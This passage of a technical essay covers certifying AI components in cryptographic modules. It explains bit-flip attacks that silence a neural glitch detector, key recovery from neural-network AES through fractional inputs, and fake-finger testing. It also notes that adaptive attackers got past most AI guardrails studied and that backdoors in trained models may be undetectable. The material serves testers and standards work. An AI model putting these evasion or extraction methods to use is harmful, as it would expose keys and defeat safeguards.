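The faults that the voltage network is supposed to detect can also damage it. Suppose its parameter $c$ is 1.5, stored as 15 steps of 0.1, or 00001111 in binary. In the usual format for signed numbers, flipping the first bit turns 15 into −113. This change to one of the network's 8,456 bits lowers $z$ by 12.8 for every window. A glitch that would have given a $z$ of 8 now gives −4.8, which is below the 2.20 needed for an alarm, so the detector misses it.

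A firmware signature doesn't help if the module checks it only at start-up and a bit flips later in working memory. Encrypting the stored parameters doesn't help much either, because the module normally has to decrypt them to use them. In a talk titled *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) warned that fault attacks can also expose a model's weights or structure. She added that a laser fault can reveal something about a user's data even when the parties compute on encrypted data.

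The laboratory can use a simulation to find the bits that silence the alarm when flipped. It flips each of the 8,456 bits in turn and reruns 10,000 recorded glitches. That is about 85 million runs of a tiny network, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. The tester then either aims a laser or a voltage glitch at the memory that holds the dangerous bits, or shows that the module detects the change in time. To detect it, the module could recompute a checksum before every decision. This would mean reading about one megabyte a second, which even a small chip should manage.

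The tester should also check whether one glitch can both corrupt the signature and prevent its own detection. This could happen if the network runs on the same processor as the RSA code, because the glitch may also make the processor skip the comparison with the threshold. A written rule has the same weakness, though only its two stored limits need protection.

### A block cipher made from neural-network parts

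A different kind of leak can occur if a vendor builds the cipher as a neural network. An engineer works out the weights by hand, without training, so that the network computes AES exactly. This design might be convenient in a device whose main processor is an AI accelerator. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the obvious way to build such a network gives away the key. Schneier (2025), in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, drew attention to an earlier version of the paper, titled *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*.

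AES begins by combining each message bit $x$ with a key bit $k$ using XOR, which gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. A neural network can compute this as

$$\text{XOR}(x,k) = \max(0,\, x-k) + \max(0,\, k-x)$$

The formula is correct for zeros and ones, but a neural network also accepts numbers in between. The attacker sets $x$ to 0.01 and then to −0.01. If $k$ is 0, the result is 0.01 both times, so the rest of the network receives the same input and produces the same output. If $k$ is 1, the results are 0.99 and 1.01, and the final outputs usually differ. The attacker should therefore be able to recover a 128-bit key with 256 queries, two per bit.

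Restricting inputs to the range 0 to 1 blocks this attack, but Shamir's talk on the same research, *Deep Neural Cryptography*, describes another that works within that range. Gerault and colleagues recovered the key in every trial on full AES-128, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research has reproduced their results.

They also designed a protected version, which forces the output to zero whenever any input is too far from a proper bit, and proved that fractional inputs reveal nothing extra. But the proof assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protection fails to turn into a bit because of rounding. They used it to recover the first round key, which is the whole key in AES-128, in 128 queries. Such a value exists in all four common floating-point formats they tried,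 so higher precision doesn't fix this. Limiting inputs to between 0 and 1 before the rounding step stops this attack, but nobody has yet proved the whole construction secure in ordinary computer arithmetic.

The leaky network would pass the algorithm tests used in module validation, because those tests submit only proper bits, which the network handles correctly. The tester would also have to submit fractions, negative numbers, infinities and any other non-bit values the interface can take, and confirm that the module rejects them. The simplest protection is to convert the message to bits in ordinary digital logic before it reaches the network, because a one-bit register can't hold a value such as 0.01.

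The same trick could occasionally help the laboratory. Shamir points out that a signature check built as a neural network may accept a fractional "signature" that no signer produced. A tester who suspects the signature backdoor described earlier should therefore also try fractional inputs.

### Are the parameters secrets?

The vendor has to treat the voltage network's parameters like private keys if they are critical parameters under the standard, but only has to stop people from altering them if they are public parameters or firmware.

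The argument for secrecy is that knowing the parameters makes evasion easier, and a successful evasion may expose a real key. Disclosing them would then contribute to a compromise, which is how the standard defines a critical parameter. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on protecting the most advanced AI models from hostile states, already groups weights with keys, repeatedly listing theft of the two as one threat. But those weights are secret because they are enormously valuable in themselves, unlike the weights of a glitch detector.

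Other arguments against secrecy are stronger. One successful extraction exposes the parameters of every module of that type, and the owner can't replace them as he would a stolen key. Keeping the parameters secret also added nothing to the earlier attack potential score, and it would prevent outside researchers from checking the network for blind spots.

Calling the voltage network's parameters critical security parameters would also have odd practical effects. The vendor wouldn't necessarily have to encrypt them inside the module, because the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 allows even private keys to be stored unencrypted there. At Level 3, though, the vendor would probably have to encrypt the network's parameters in every firmware update. That edition also requires a way to erase all unprotected sensitive security parameters, including public ones. Erasing the voltage network would leave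 the module without an alarm until someone reloaded the firmware, while a thief could still read the same parameters from any other module on sale.

I think the parameters of a network that is identical in every module should count as firmware, as a bitstream does. The vendor would sign them, only a signed update could change them, and nobody would have to hide or erase them. When testing the module, the laboratory should assume that attackers know the parameters. A module that is safe only while its parameters stay secret should fail. A vendor may still keep them confidential for commercial reasons.

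Other kinds of parameters need different treatment:

| Parameters | What an attacker gains by reading them | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by every module of the type | A cheaper search for evasive inputs | Protect from alteration |
| Calibration values unique to one module | A way to adapt a known glitch to that module | Protect like a key and erase with the keys |
| Adjusted during use by the owner | Possibly traces of keys or personal data | Protect like a key and erase with the keys |
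| A neural cipher with the key built into its weights | The key | The weights are the key |

The second row follows from the individual calibration suggested earlier, which only helps if a thief can't read the calibration values. Erasing them along with the keys does no harm, because the alarm is no longer needed once the keys are gone.

### The standard leakage test

ISO/IEC 17825 is the international standard for testing whether a module leaks secrets through its power consumption, emissions or timing. Its main statistical tool is Welch's t-test. The laboratory makes two groups of recordings, for example one in which the module encrypts the same message every time and one in which the message is random. At each moment in the recordings, it computes

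$$t = \frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is a group's average power, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of recordings. If $t$ is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the module's power consumption probably depends on the data.

Without any leak, about 7 moments in a million would cross that limit by chance. A recording with 100,000 independent moments would give a false alarm about half the time, so testers usually repeat the experiment and count only moments that cross the limit both times. Small leaks also take many recordings to detect. If the two averages differ by 2% of the noise's standard deviation, the laboratory needs about 100,000 recordings in each group before $t$ typically reaches 4.5. A module that passes with 10,000 recordings could still leak to someone who makes 300,000.

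FIPS 140-3 doesn't appear to require this test yet, because NIST must first approve the test metrics for non-invasive security. Until then, countermeasures against leakage fall under "mitigation of other attacks", so the vendor of a Level 3 module can list one based on documentation, just as it can list the voltage network.

To test a learned component for leaks, the laboratory must first decide which secret to look for. Horvath and colleagues used the t-test in two forms, one comparing fixed with random inputs and the other comparing fixed with random weights. Leaked inputs would be a problem for a fingerprint matcher, but not for a component that reads voltages, which aren't secret. The weight test requires a special sample whose parameters the tester can change, and it is worth doing only if the weights need to stay secret. In either form, a positive result shows only that something leaks.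 To find out how much an attacker could recover, the tester still has to attempt the extraction.

The voltage network also needs a version of the test that a conventional module doesn't. The network reads the chip's own supply voltage, so its score might depend on the key in use, and anyone who could read the score would then have a small power monitor inside the module. The laboratory can collect one group of scores with a fixed key and another with random keys, then run the t-test on these scores instead of on oscilloscope recordings. Each window covers 32 milliseconds, so recording 200,000 windows, 100,000 per group, takes a little under two hours if none overlap, plus the time needed to change keys.

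## How do existing schemes certify parts that are only statistically reliable?

The voltage network will make some mistakes however carefully the vendor trains it, and no official scheme specifies how many are acceptable. Fingerprint readers also make mistakes, and a healthy noise source sometimes looks broken by chance, but laboratories test both and vendors get certificates. Both kinds of certification use numerical limits and require more than a good score.

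### Three error rates for fingerprints and faces

The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers, among other things, the fingerprint or face matcher in a phone or security key. Accredited laboratories measure three rates:

- The false accept rate is the share of attempts in which the device accepts the wrong person, who simply presents his own finger or face.
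- The false reject rate is the share of attempts in which the device turns away its rightful user.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of attempts with a fake, such as a gelatin finger, that the device accepts.

For a matcher, a false reject is a false alarm, and the other two errors are misses. The false accept rate is like the voltage network's accuracy on ordinary recordings. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate does not show what happens under a dedicated attack, which is why the programme measures fakes separately.

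A vendor can choose among four levels:

| Level | People in the test of false accepts and rejects | Limit on false accepts | Limit on false rejects | Limit on accepted fakes of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

One paragraph of the requirements assigns the false accept limits differently, but the numbers of people tested make sense only with the limits shown here. At the two levels that test 25 people, the vendor must also submit its own test data showing a false accept rate of at most 0.01%. The laboratory checks the vendor's report and compares the claimed rate with the results of its own, much smaller test.

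The laboratory can test for an error rate of one in 10,000 with only 245 people because it stores everyone's prints and afterwards compares each person with every other, which gives $245 \times 244 / 2 = 29{,}890$ pairs. If the matcher accepts none of them, the $3/n$ rule used earlier applies, with 1.61 in place of 3 because the programme requires only 80% confidence. The upper limit on the false accept rate is then $1.61/29{,}890$, or about 0.005%.

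This treats the pairs as independent, although the same 245 people supply all of them. If there are any false accepts, the laboratory uses bootstrapping, a more careful method. It draws 245 people from the test group at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the rate. It does this at least 1,000 times, and 80% of the results must be below the limit. If one person with an unusual print causes most of the errors, the results will vary widely and the matcher is more likely to fail.

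A confidence level of 80% is lenient because a matcher whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass about one time in five, compared with one in 20 at the more usual 95%. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance.

### Fake fingers and who invents them

For the third rate, the laboratory enrols 15 people and chooses 14 kinds of fake. It makes one fake of each kind for each person, 210 in total, and presents each fake ten times. That gives 150 attempts per kind. The device may accept at most ten of these under the 7% limit and 22 under the 15% limit.

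The FIDO Alliance uses a simplified version of the attack potential factors to sort fakes by the effort they need. It gives a product no credit for being hard to obtain or for keeping its design secret, because anyone can buy it.

- Level A fakes take a layman up to a day. Examples are a fingerprint printed on paper and a photo of a face on a phone screen. The laboratory tests six kinds.
- Level B fakes take up to a week and some proficiency. Examples are gelatin or silicone casts of a finger and paper masks of a face. The laboratory tests eight kinds.
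- Level C fakes need experts, special equipment or more than a week. Examples are silicone masks and model fingers that imitate sweat or blood flow. The test does not include them.

A certificate is therefore no evidence that a device can resist a skilled attacker. Even for the simpler fakes, the percentage can understate a thief's chance of getting in. Suppose 14 of the 15 gelatin fingers never work and the other one works every time. The device has accepted ten of 150 attempts and passes at the strictest level, although one owner in the test has no protection against that kind of fake. If the successes were spread evenly, each attempt would have a 7% chance of working, and a thief who could try five times would get in about 30% of the time.

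The limit on fakes also applies to the observed share of successful attempts, with no margin for statistical error. Ten successes in 150 independent attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 11% at 95% confidence, and ten attempts with the same fake are hardly independent.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for this kind of test, defines the measures and what a laboratory must report, but leaves the pass mark to each scheme. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes a second-level test that iBeta, a testing laboratory, based on the standard. For a complete matching system, iBeta used five kinds of fake, with at most $300 of materials for each, and allowed no more than 1% of 300 attempts to succeed. A buyer who sees "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" on a product therefore needs to ask which limit applied.

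A related series, ISO/IEC 19989, adapts biometric testing to the Common Criteria. Part 2 covers recognition errors and Part 3 covers fakes. In another attack, someone bypasses the sensor and feeds a false image straight to the matcher. According to the FIDO Alliance, the series mostly leaves this attack to ordinary security evaluation. The voltage network has the same weak point, and a laboratory that only makes glitches at the power connector would not find out whether an attacker could send the network false readings.

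FIDO controls how the tester's own ideas affect the result. Four of the eight Level B kinds of fake must be tailored to the technology under test, so the laboratory needs access to the product before it chooses them. For a reader that senses electrical conductivity, it might coat a silicone finger with graphite. FIDO's biometric secretariat approves the choice and tries to keep the fakes roughly equivalent across laboratories. The laboratory must also check that each fake is good enough, for example by showing that it fools a reader with no protection against fakes. Otherwise the product would get credit for rejecting a badly made fake. Glitch testing needs the same check, done on an unprotected processor.

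This is only a limited form of adaptive attack. The laboratory gives the vendor its recipes well before the test, then makes the fakes and counts how many work. A thief would change the recipe after each failure. A laboratory that did the same would learn more about the product, but other laboratories would find its result harder to reproduce.

When a new kind of fake appears, the FIDO Alliance can add it to the requirements. In August 2023 it added deepfake videos to Levels A and B. Animating a single photo of someone's face with a cheap tool now counts as a Level A attack. A face matcher certified in 2022 passed a test that didn't require deepfake videos at either level. The FIDO Alliance also expects to move attacks to easier levels as instructions for them spread, so the same certificate level may cover different attacks a few years later.

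### Testing a physical noise source

A noise source turns an unpredictable physical process, such as small variations in an oscillator's timing, into samples that a module uses to make keys. There is no correct output to compare these samples with. The US standard for such sources, SP 800-90B, covers both their design and the tests for validating them, according to NIST's summary. It measures unpredictability as min-entropy, the $-\log_2 p$ used earlier, where $p$ is the chance that an attacker's best single guess is right.

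The vendor records a million consecutive samples. It then restarts the source 1,000 times and records 1,000 samples after each restart, as atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* explains. The laboratory runs a standard tool on these files. Unless the samples appear to be independent and identically distributed, the tool applies ten estimators and keeps the lowest estimate. The simplest counts how often the most common value occurs. Others look for repeated strings or try to predict each sample from earlier ones.

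The restarts can reveal a fault that a single long recording would miss. A source might produce a million random-looking samples but begin with the same few every time someone switches it on. The tool puts the restart samples in a table, with one row for each restart, and estimates the entropy along both the rows and the columns. If all 1,000 restarts begin with the same value, the first column will contain only that value. The source fails validation if either estimate is less than half the original one.

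One of the restart checks is itself flawed. It looks for a value that occurs too often in any row or column. Its designers intended it to reject 1% of good sources, but according to *Care and Feeding of SP800 90B*, the theoretical rejection rate is nearly 100% for sources with many possible values. The limit assumes that only the source's most likely value could become the most common one in a row, but with 256 possible values, any of them might be unusually common by chance. *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* raises the same objection, but finds that most of the other statistical tests work as expected. A standards body that writes a test for fault detectors should first try the test on detectors it knows to be good and others it knows to be bad.

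Even a correct set of estimators is not enough. The vendor must also submit its own entropy estimate with technical support from an analysis of the noise source, as Hall and Celi (2023), in *Lessons Learned Validating 90B Entropy Sources*, remind vendors and laboratories. The source gets credit for no more than the lower of the two figures:

$$H = \min(H_{\text{vendor}},\, H_{\text{tests}})$$

Good test results therefore can't raise the vendor's estimate, but bad ones can lower it.

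### Health tests inside the module

A noise source may fail years after validation because of ageing, heat or a manufacturing defect, so SP 800-90B requires the module to keep testing it. The simplest of these health tests, the repetition count test, counts how many times in a row the source has produced the same value. If the count reaches a cutoff $C$, the module reports an error.

The cutoff follows from two numbers, the entropy per sample $H$ and the acceptable false alarm probability $\alpha$. After any sample, the chance that the next $C-1$ samples all have the same value is at most $2^{-H(C-1)}$. Setting this to be no greater than $\alpha$ gives

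$$C = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{-\log_2 \alpha}{H} \right\rceil$$

With one bit of entropy per sample and $\alpha = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the cutoff is $1 + 20 = 21$, so the alarm sounds at 21 identical samples in a row. A source with only half a bit per sample would need a cutoff of 41. Leidos (2013) gives $2^{-30}$ as NIST's recommended probability in an early draft, which would raise the cutoff for the one-bit source to 31.

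A fair coin takes about 2.1 million tosses on average to give 21 identical results in a row, so even at odds of one in a million, a healthy source that produces 1,000 samples a second would raise a false alarm about every 35 minutes. The voltage network, which makes 1,000 decisions a second, has the same problem.

Making false alarms rarer also makes real failures harder to detect. SP 800-90B's other standard health test, the adaptive proportion test, counts how often the first value in a window occurs in that window. Müller's code for the Linux kernel raises the alarm if the first value occurs 325 times in a window of 512, for a false alarm probability of $2^{-30}$. If a module applied this test to single bits, a source that had drifted to 60% ones would set off the alarm in only about 4% of windows, and one at 55% ones in roughly one window in 20,000. Hill (2024), in *The SP 800-90B Approved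 Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, concludes that the standard procedure for setting cutoffs produces weak tests for most noise sources, though designers may choose stricter cutoffs.

A module can use a more sensitive test if a single alarm does little harm. Kelsey, a computer scientist at NIST, suggests that instead of shutting down at the first failed test, a module could withhold the source's output, run more tests, or track the last 64 results and stop only after too many failures. With the invented voltage alarm, the module could similarly respond to a low score by holding back its signature for a few milliseconds and computing it again, and erase its keys only after a very high score or repeated alarms. A false alarm would then usually delay a signature by milliseconds rather than erase all the keys. The module would have to decide how to respond before a faulty signature leaves it.

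### Why Germany requires a model of the source

An approved random number generator started from a known seed would pass the estimators and the health tests, as would the output of a cipher with a known key. The generator's output has no entropy for someone who knows the seed, but no test of the output alone can detect this. The argument that backdoors in trained models can be undetectable is of the same kind.

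In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), specialists from NIST and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security compare the two countries' rules. They agree that a trustworthy entropy estimate requires knowledge of the physical process, and that statistical tests of the output can only be a "sanity check" on that estimate.

AIS 31, the German scheme for evaluating physical noise sources under the Common Criteria, requires developers to explain more than the US standard does. Its main requirement is a stochastic model, a mathematical description of the probabilities with which the source produces its raw values. The developer must justify the model from the circuit's design and the scientific literature, then use it to derive a lower limit on the entropy.

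In a very simple model, for example, each bit might be independent of the others, with a probability of being one that always stays between 0.45 and 0.55. Each bit's min-entropy is then at least $-\log_2 0.55$, or about 0.86 bits. The developer would have to explain from the circuit's physics why the bits are independent and why the probability stays in that range. Measurements could show that the explanation is wrong, but the developer couldn't use them in place of it.

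The AIS 31 class PTG.2 requires each output bit to have at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy, so the best guess is right at most 50.7% of the time. This simple source would fall short, but combining several raw bits into each output bit could raise the min-entropy enough. The evaluator also runs four statistical tests on the output. According to Barker and colleagues, these tests can disprove an entropy claim but can't verify one.

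The two schemes also differ on health tests. SP 800-90B specifies two tests and lets the developer add or substitute others. AIS 31 has no approved list, so the developer must choose tests that suit the model and show that they work. The simple source, for example, would need a test that detects when the probability of a one leaves the range from 0.45 to 0.55. The German approach demands more expertise from everyone involved, but the US scheme isn't simple either. The April 2026 International Cryptographic Module Conference had a dozen talks in its random number generation track, including one titled "How to Finagle a Decimation Testing Pass".

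### A private test of AI guardrails

NSS Labs, a company in Texas that tests security products, has begun a programme to test "AI protection systems", which sit outside a language model and try to block malicious prompts, leaks of sensitive data and misuse of tools. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2026) describes seven areas of testing, including resistance to attack, accuracy in enforcing policies, and speed. It plans hundreds of thousands of test runs, with several variations of each attack. Keysight, which makes test equipment, is the lead partner.

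All of this is the company's own account of its method. No results for AI protection systems appear to be public yet, so readers can't judge how well the test separates good products from bad ones. The company does publish results for other kinds of product. For example, NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* announces a free report on a cloud security service.

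Two of its choices matter for cryptographic modules. NSS Labs says it doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, so that they can't tune their products to the test, whereas FIDO laboratories give vendors the recipes for the fakes. Hiding cases makes the test harder to game, but even a large hidden collection is fixed. Attackers who adjusted their prompts to each defence got past most of the guardrails that Nasr and colleagues examined, so the number of test runs is a poor guide to the test's strength.

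NSS Labs also tests each product against the features its vendor documents. This is fair to specialised products, but a vendor can avoid a difficult test by not claiming the feature. Module validation has the same weakness when the vendor decides whether to list fault injection among the attacks its module mitigates.

### What carries over to a learned component

Fixed numerical limits would be the easiest part to borrow. A standard could cap false erasures per year and misses for each kind of glitch, and specify how many modules and trials to test. But the FIDO percentages would be far too lenient for the voltage network. A phone typically stops accepting fingerprints after a few failures, and the thief needs a copy of the owner's print. A thief who practises on his own module faces neither obstacle, so the standard would also need a limit based on the effort an adaptive search takes. There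 is also a reason to report results separately for each glitch and each module, since an average can hide an attack that works every time, like the gelatin finger.

Somebody would also have to maintain a list of attacks for the laboratories. The FIDO Alliance has a working group and a secretariat for this. A gelatin recipe can work on many fingerprint readers, but a successful glitch depends on the particular chip, circuit board and capacitors, so a list of finished waveforms would soon be useless. A better list would give methods, such as the repeated dips and added noise described earlier, and let the laboratory work out the settings for each product. The standards body could publish the methods and keep the laboratory's exact settings from the vendor until after the test. Each certificate should name the edition of the list, so that a buyer can see which attacks were added later.

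The requirement for a physical explanation may be the most valuable part of noise source validation. The vendor of the voltage network could be asked to show from the processor's design, and confirm by measurement, that no dip shallower or shorter than a certain limit can cause a useful fault. The vendor would then prove with a verifier that the network flags every window a deeper or longer dip can produce. This second step is realistic for a network with 1,057 parameters but not for a large fingerprint matcher. The first step differs from noise source validation because a thief who reads the vendor's argument will look for a kind of disturbance it leaves out, whereas reading the stochastic model of an oscillator doesn't change the oscillator's timing.

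Monitoring in use would help with ageing and broken parts. The module could check that its sensor readings stay within the range of the training data, which should catch the kind of drift that Cetin and colleagues produced by heating a chip. A small circuit could also create a harmless voltage dip once a day to confirm that the network still flags it. But a health test on a noise source works because many failures change the output, whereas when a thief gets a glitch past the voltage network, the score looks normal and the module has no record of the failure. The owner may learn of it only when someone uses the stolen key.

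## What do AI security standards and laws require of these products?

Fingerprint readers and noise sources have their own certification schemes. The voltage network has none, but a vendor that sold it in Europe and the United States would still face general rules on AI and product security. The AI standards name attacks such as evasion but set no pass marks, and the EU's legal requirement to resist them probably doesn't apply to most cryptographic modules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does apply, and one way of complying with it involves a scored attack, but none of its security requirements are specific to AI.

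### ISO/IEC 26160 and the Common Criteria

ISO/IEC 26160 is the companion project to ISO/IEC 25959, the draft on attack potential for neural networks. According to ISO/IEC, the companion project will provide application notes for evaluators and consider a new class of security requirements for AI.

The application notes would explain how existing evaluation steps apply to AI. For example, a note on searching for publicly known weaknesses could tell evaluators to include research on evasion, and explain how to recognise papers relevant to a voltage sensor.

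The new class would affect what a vendor can claim. A vendor selects from the Common Criteria's catalogue of security functions when writing its claims. For the voltage network, it could select the existing requirement for resistance to physical attack and specify the kinds of tampering and the parts protected. The wording would be the same if the module used a written rule instead of a network. An "extended" class adds requirements that aren't in the catalogue. It might let the vendor claim that the network withstands crafted inputs, or that nobody can change its parameters during use. These two examples are guesses, because the wording of the class isn't public.

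An AI requirement would have to supplement the existing requirement for resistance to physical attack, not replace it. A neural network could detect every glitch it was designed to detect, and an attacker could still extract the module's key with a laser. The existing requirement covers whether the module's protections withstand attack, which matters more to the buyer than how well the network performs.

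In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed ISO/IEC 26160 at stage 20.00, as a newly registered project. Three of its five editors also work on ISO/IEC 25959, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, so the requirements and the scores may fit together well. The same working group is drafting guidance on the move to the 2025 editions of ISO/IEC 19790 and ISO/IEC 24759, but its March 2026 record includes no AI project for those two standards. The new AI requirements could therefore apply to a smart card chip with a Common Criteria certificate, but would not apply to a module with only a FIPS certificate.

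### ETSI's baseline standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, contains 13 principles for securing AI from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Like other European standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

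The standard defines an AI system as any engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition includes the voltage network and, read literally, also includes a rule that erases the keys when the voltage falls below 1.08 volts.

Several provisions answer problems described earlier:

- Developers and operators must make sure that the system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures.
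- Developers must test every model as part of a security assessment before they release it. They should also check whether its outputs let users reverse engineer it.
- Anyone who plans to use a model that someone else has released must rerun the evaluations on it.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again.
- Developers must document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They should also record the date and time.

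None of these provisions sets a numerical requirement. One vendor might try 100 random glitches and another might pay for a two-week adaptive search, and both could claim to have tested the network. An assessor would have no agreed basis for rejecting the weaker test.

ETSI's division of duties also suits online services better than sealed hardware. ETSI requires the "system operator" to test before deployment with the developer's support. For a hardware security module, the operator would probably be the customer, such as a bank. A bank doesn't have glitching equipment and doesn't want to attack the module that will hold its keys, so it would have to rely on a laboratory. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them. It also recommends that designers allow for human oversight, but a person can't oversee an alarm that has to act within milliseconds.

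A separate document, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess a system against the standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it in January 2026 as still in development. Two other ETSI documents, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) and the technical report TR 103 910, are more general. TR 103 910 offers metrics for the robustness and security of machine-learning systems, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. Metrics let laboratories report results in the same form, but someone still has to decide which result is good enough, and ISO/IEC 24029 also leaves that decision open.

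### ITU-T's two projects

ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency, has two relevant projects. The more advanced is X.2211, *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), which covers six stages in a system's life, from planning to maintenance. The responsible study group "determined" the text on 10 June 2026, meaning it considered the text ready for governments to review before final approval. In mid-October ITU-T still listed it as determined, not approved.

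The other project is closer to what a laboratory needs. ITU-T's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026), known as X.seg-AI, would define indicators and evaluation methods for data, models and their environment. Its proposers, who include China Mobile and Alibaba, argue that there is no unified standard for evaluating AI security, so results may not be objective. ITU-T expects to finish the guidelines in early 2028.

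ITU-T recommendations are voluntary unless a government adopts them or a contract requires them. Both projects also cover AI systems in general, so their indicators are unlikely to specify details such as how deep a voltage glitch a tester should try.

### NIST's guidance for organisations

NIST runs the validation programme and also writes guidance on AI security, but mainly for organisations that use or develop AI systems. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". In NIST's new documents, the new term presumably covers even small networks, such as one with 1,057 parameters. A search for NIST's guidance therefore needs to include both the old and new terms.

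The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published the preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The profile covers managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems and using AI to improve cybersecurity (NIST, *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, 2025). The part on securing AI is for organisations that add an AI system to their operations, and its examples include power grids that use AI to balance loads (quoted in Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*). A bank could use the profile to decide whether to buy an AI-enabled module, but it wouldn't give a laboratory a way to test one.

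The control overlays are more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security measures for government systems, and an overlay selects and adapts measures for a particular situation. NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January, based on the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues classify. The possible measures include penetration testing, quality metrics, input validation and records of where components came from.

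However, the outline wouldn't change much in the catalogue's own requirements. Its summary table gives 11 example measures. NIST plans to add explanatory discussion to all of them and recommend a setting for one, but it doesn't plan to rewrite any of the requirements. The two use cases are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The first would fit the cooling-fan model mentioned earlier, but not the voltage network. The list includes automatic voltage controls, but that measure protects equipment from a bad power supply and doesn't test an AI component that detects one.

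NIST hoped to issue full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the newest overlay text on 20 October, when NIST renamed the project for the executive order. NIST says organisations may follow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

NIST is also updating its classification of attacks. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft by Maia Hamin (NIST, 2026) with the same title as the work of Vassilev and colleagues, and asked for comments by 18 December. The draft focuses on AI agents, and none of the module components described so far resembles one.

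### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The vendor must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum success rate for attackers, and leaves such details largely to future benchmarks and technical standards.

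The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than is usual in this field. In Article 15, it mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act treats resistance to crafted inputs as part of cybersecurity, which matters for how it relates to the Cyber Resilience Act.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices, it has postponed them to 2 August 2028.

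An AI-enabled module has to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act only if its learned component is high-risk. The component would most likely be high-risk because it is used in critical infrastructure. Annex III includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers data centres, cloud services and the companies that issue digital certificates. Certificate issuers keep their signing keys in hardware security modules. The Act defines safety components to include parts whose failure endangers people or property, so a regulator might argue that a tamper alarm qualifies.

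Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which largely answers this argument. The voltage network only protects keys, so it should be outside the high-risk class. But recitals only help courts interpret a law and can't override its articles. The vendor also couldn't rely on the recital if the same network switched off the power to prevent a fire, because the network would no longer be intended solely for cybersecurity.

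Fingerprint matchers have a firmer exemption because it is in the Act's operative text. The biometric category in Annex III covers remote identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who he claims to be. That exclusion covers a security key that compares a finger with the key owner's stored print. Even a device that identified which of five colleagues had touched it would probably not count as remote identification, because each of them has to put a finger on the reader.

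A module that uses a model to detect abnormal key use might fall under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour. A model that only flags unusual requests to a key seems to be outside this category, but it might be inside if it scored individual administrators and their employer used the scores in staff reviews.

The other is a module built into a product that a safety law covers. For example, an insulin pump might use the module to check a doctor's signed commands. A false alarm that erased the keys could prevent the doctor from changing a dangerous dose. The recital's exclusion is about critical infrastructure, so the pump's maker couldn't safely rely on it.

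I think the exemptions hold for most modules, though, so the EU law that most clearly describes evasion and poisoning doesn't require the vendor of a typical AI-enabled module to defend against either.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that has a data connection, whether or not it contains AI. Vendors may assess ordinary products themselves. The Act requires stricter assessment for "important" products and for a smaller class of "critical" ones.

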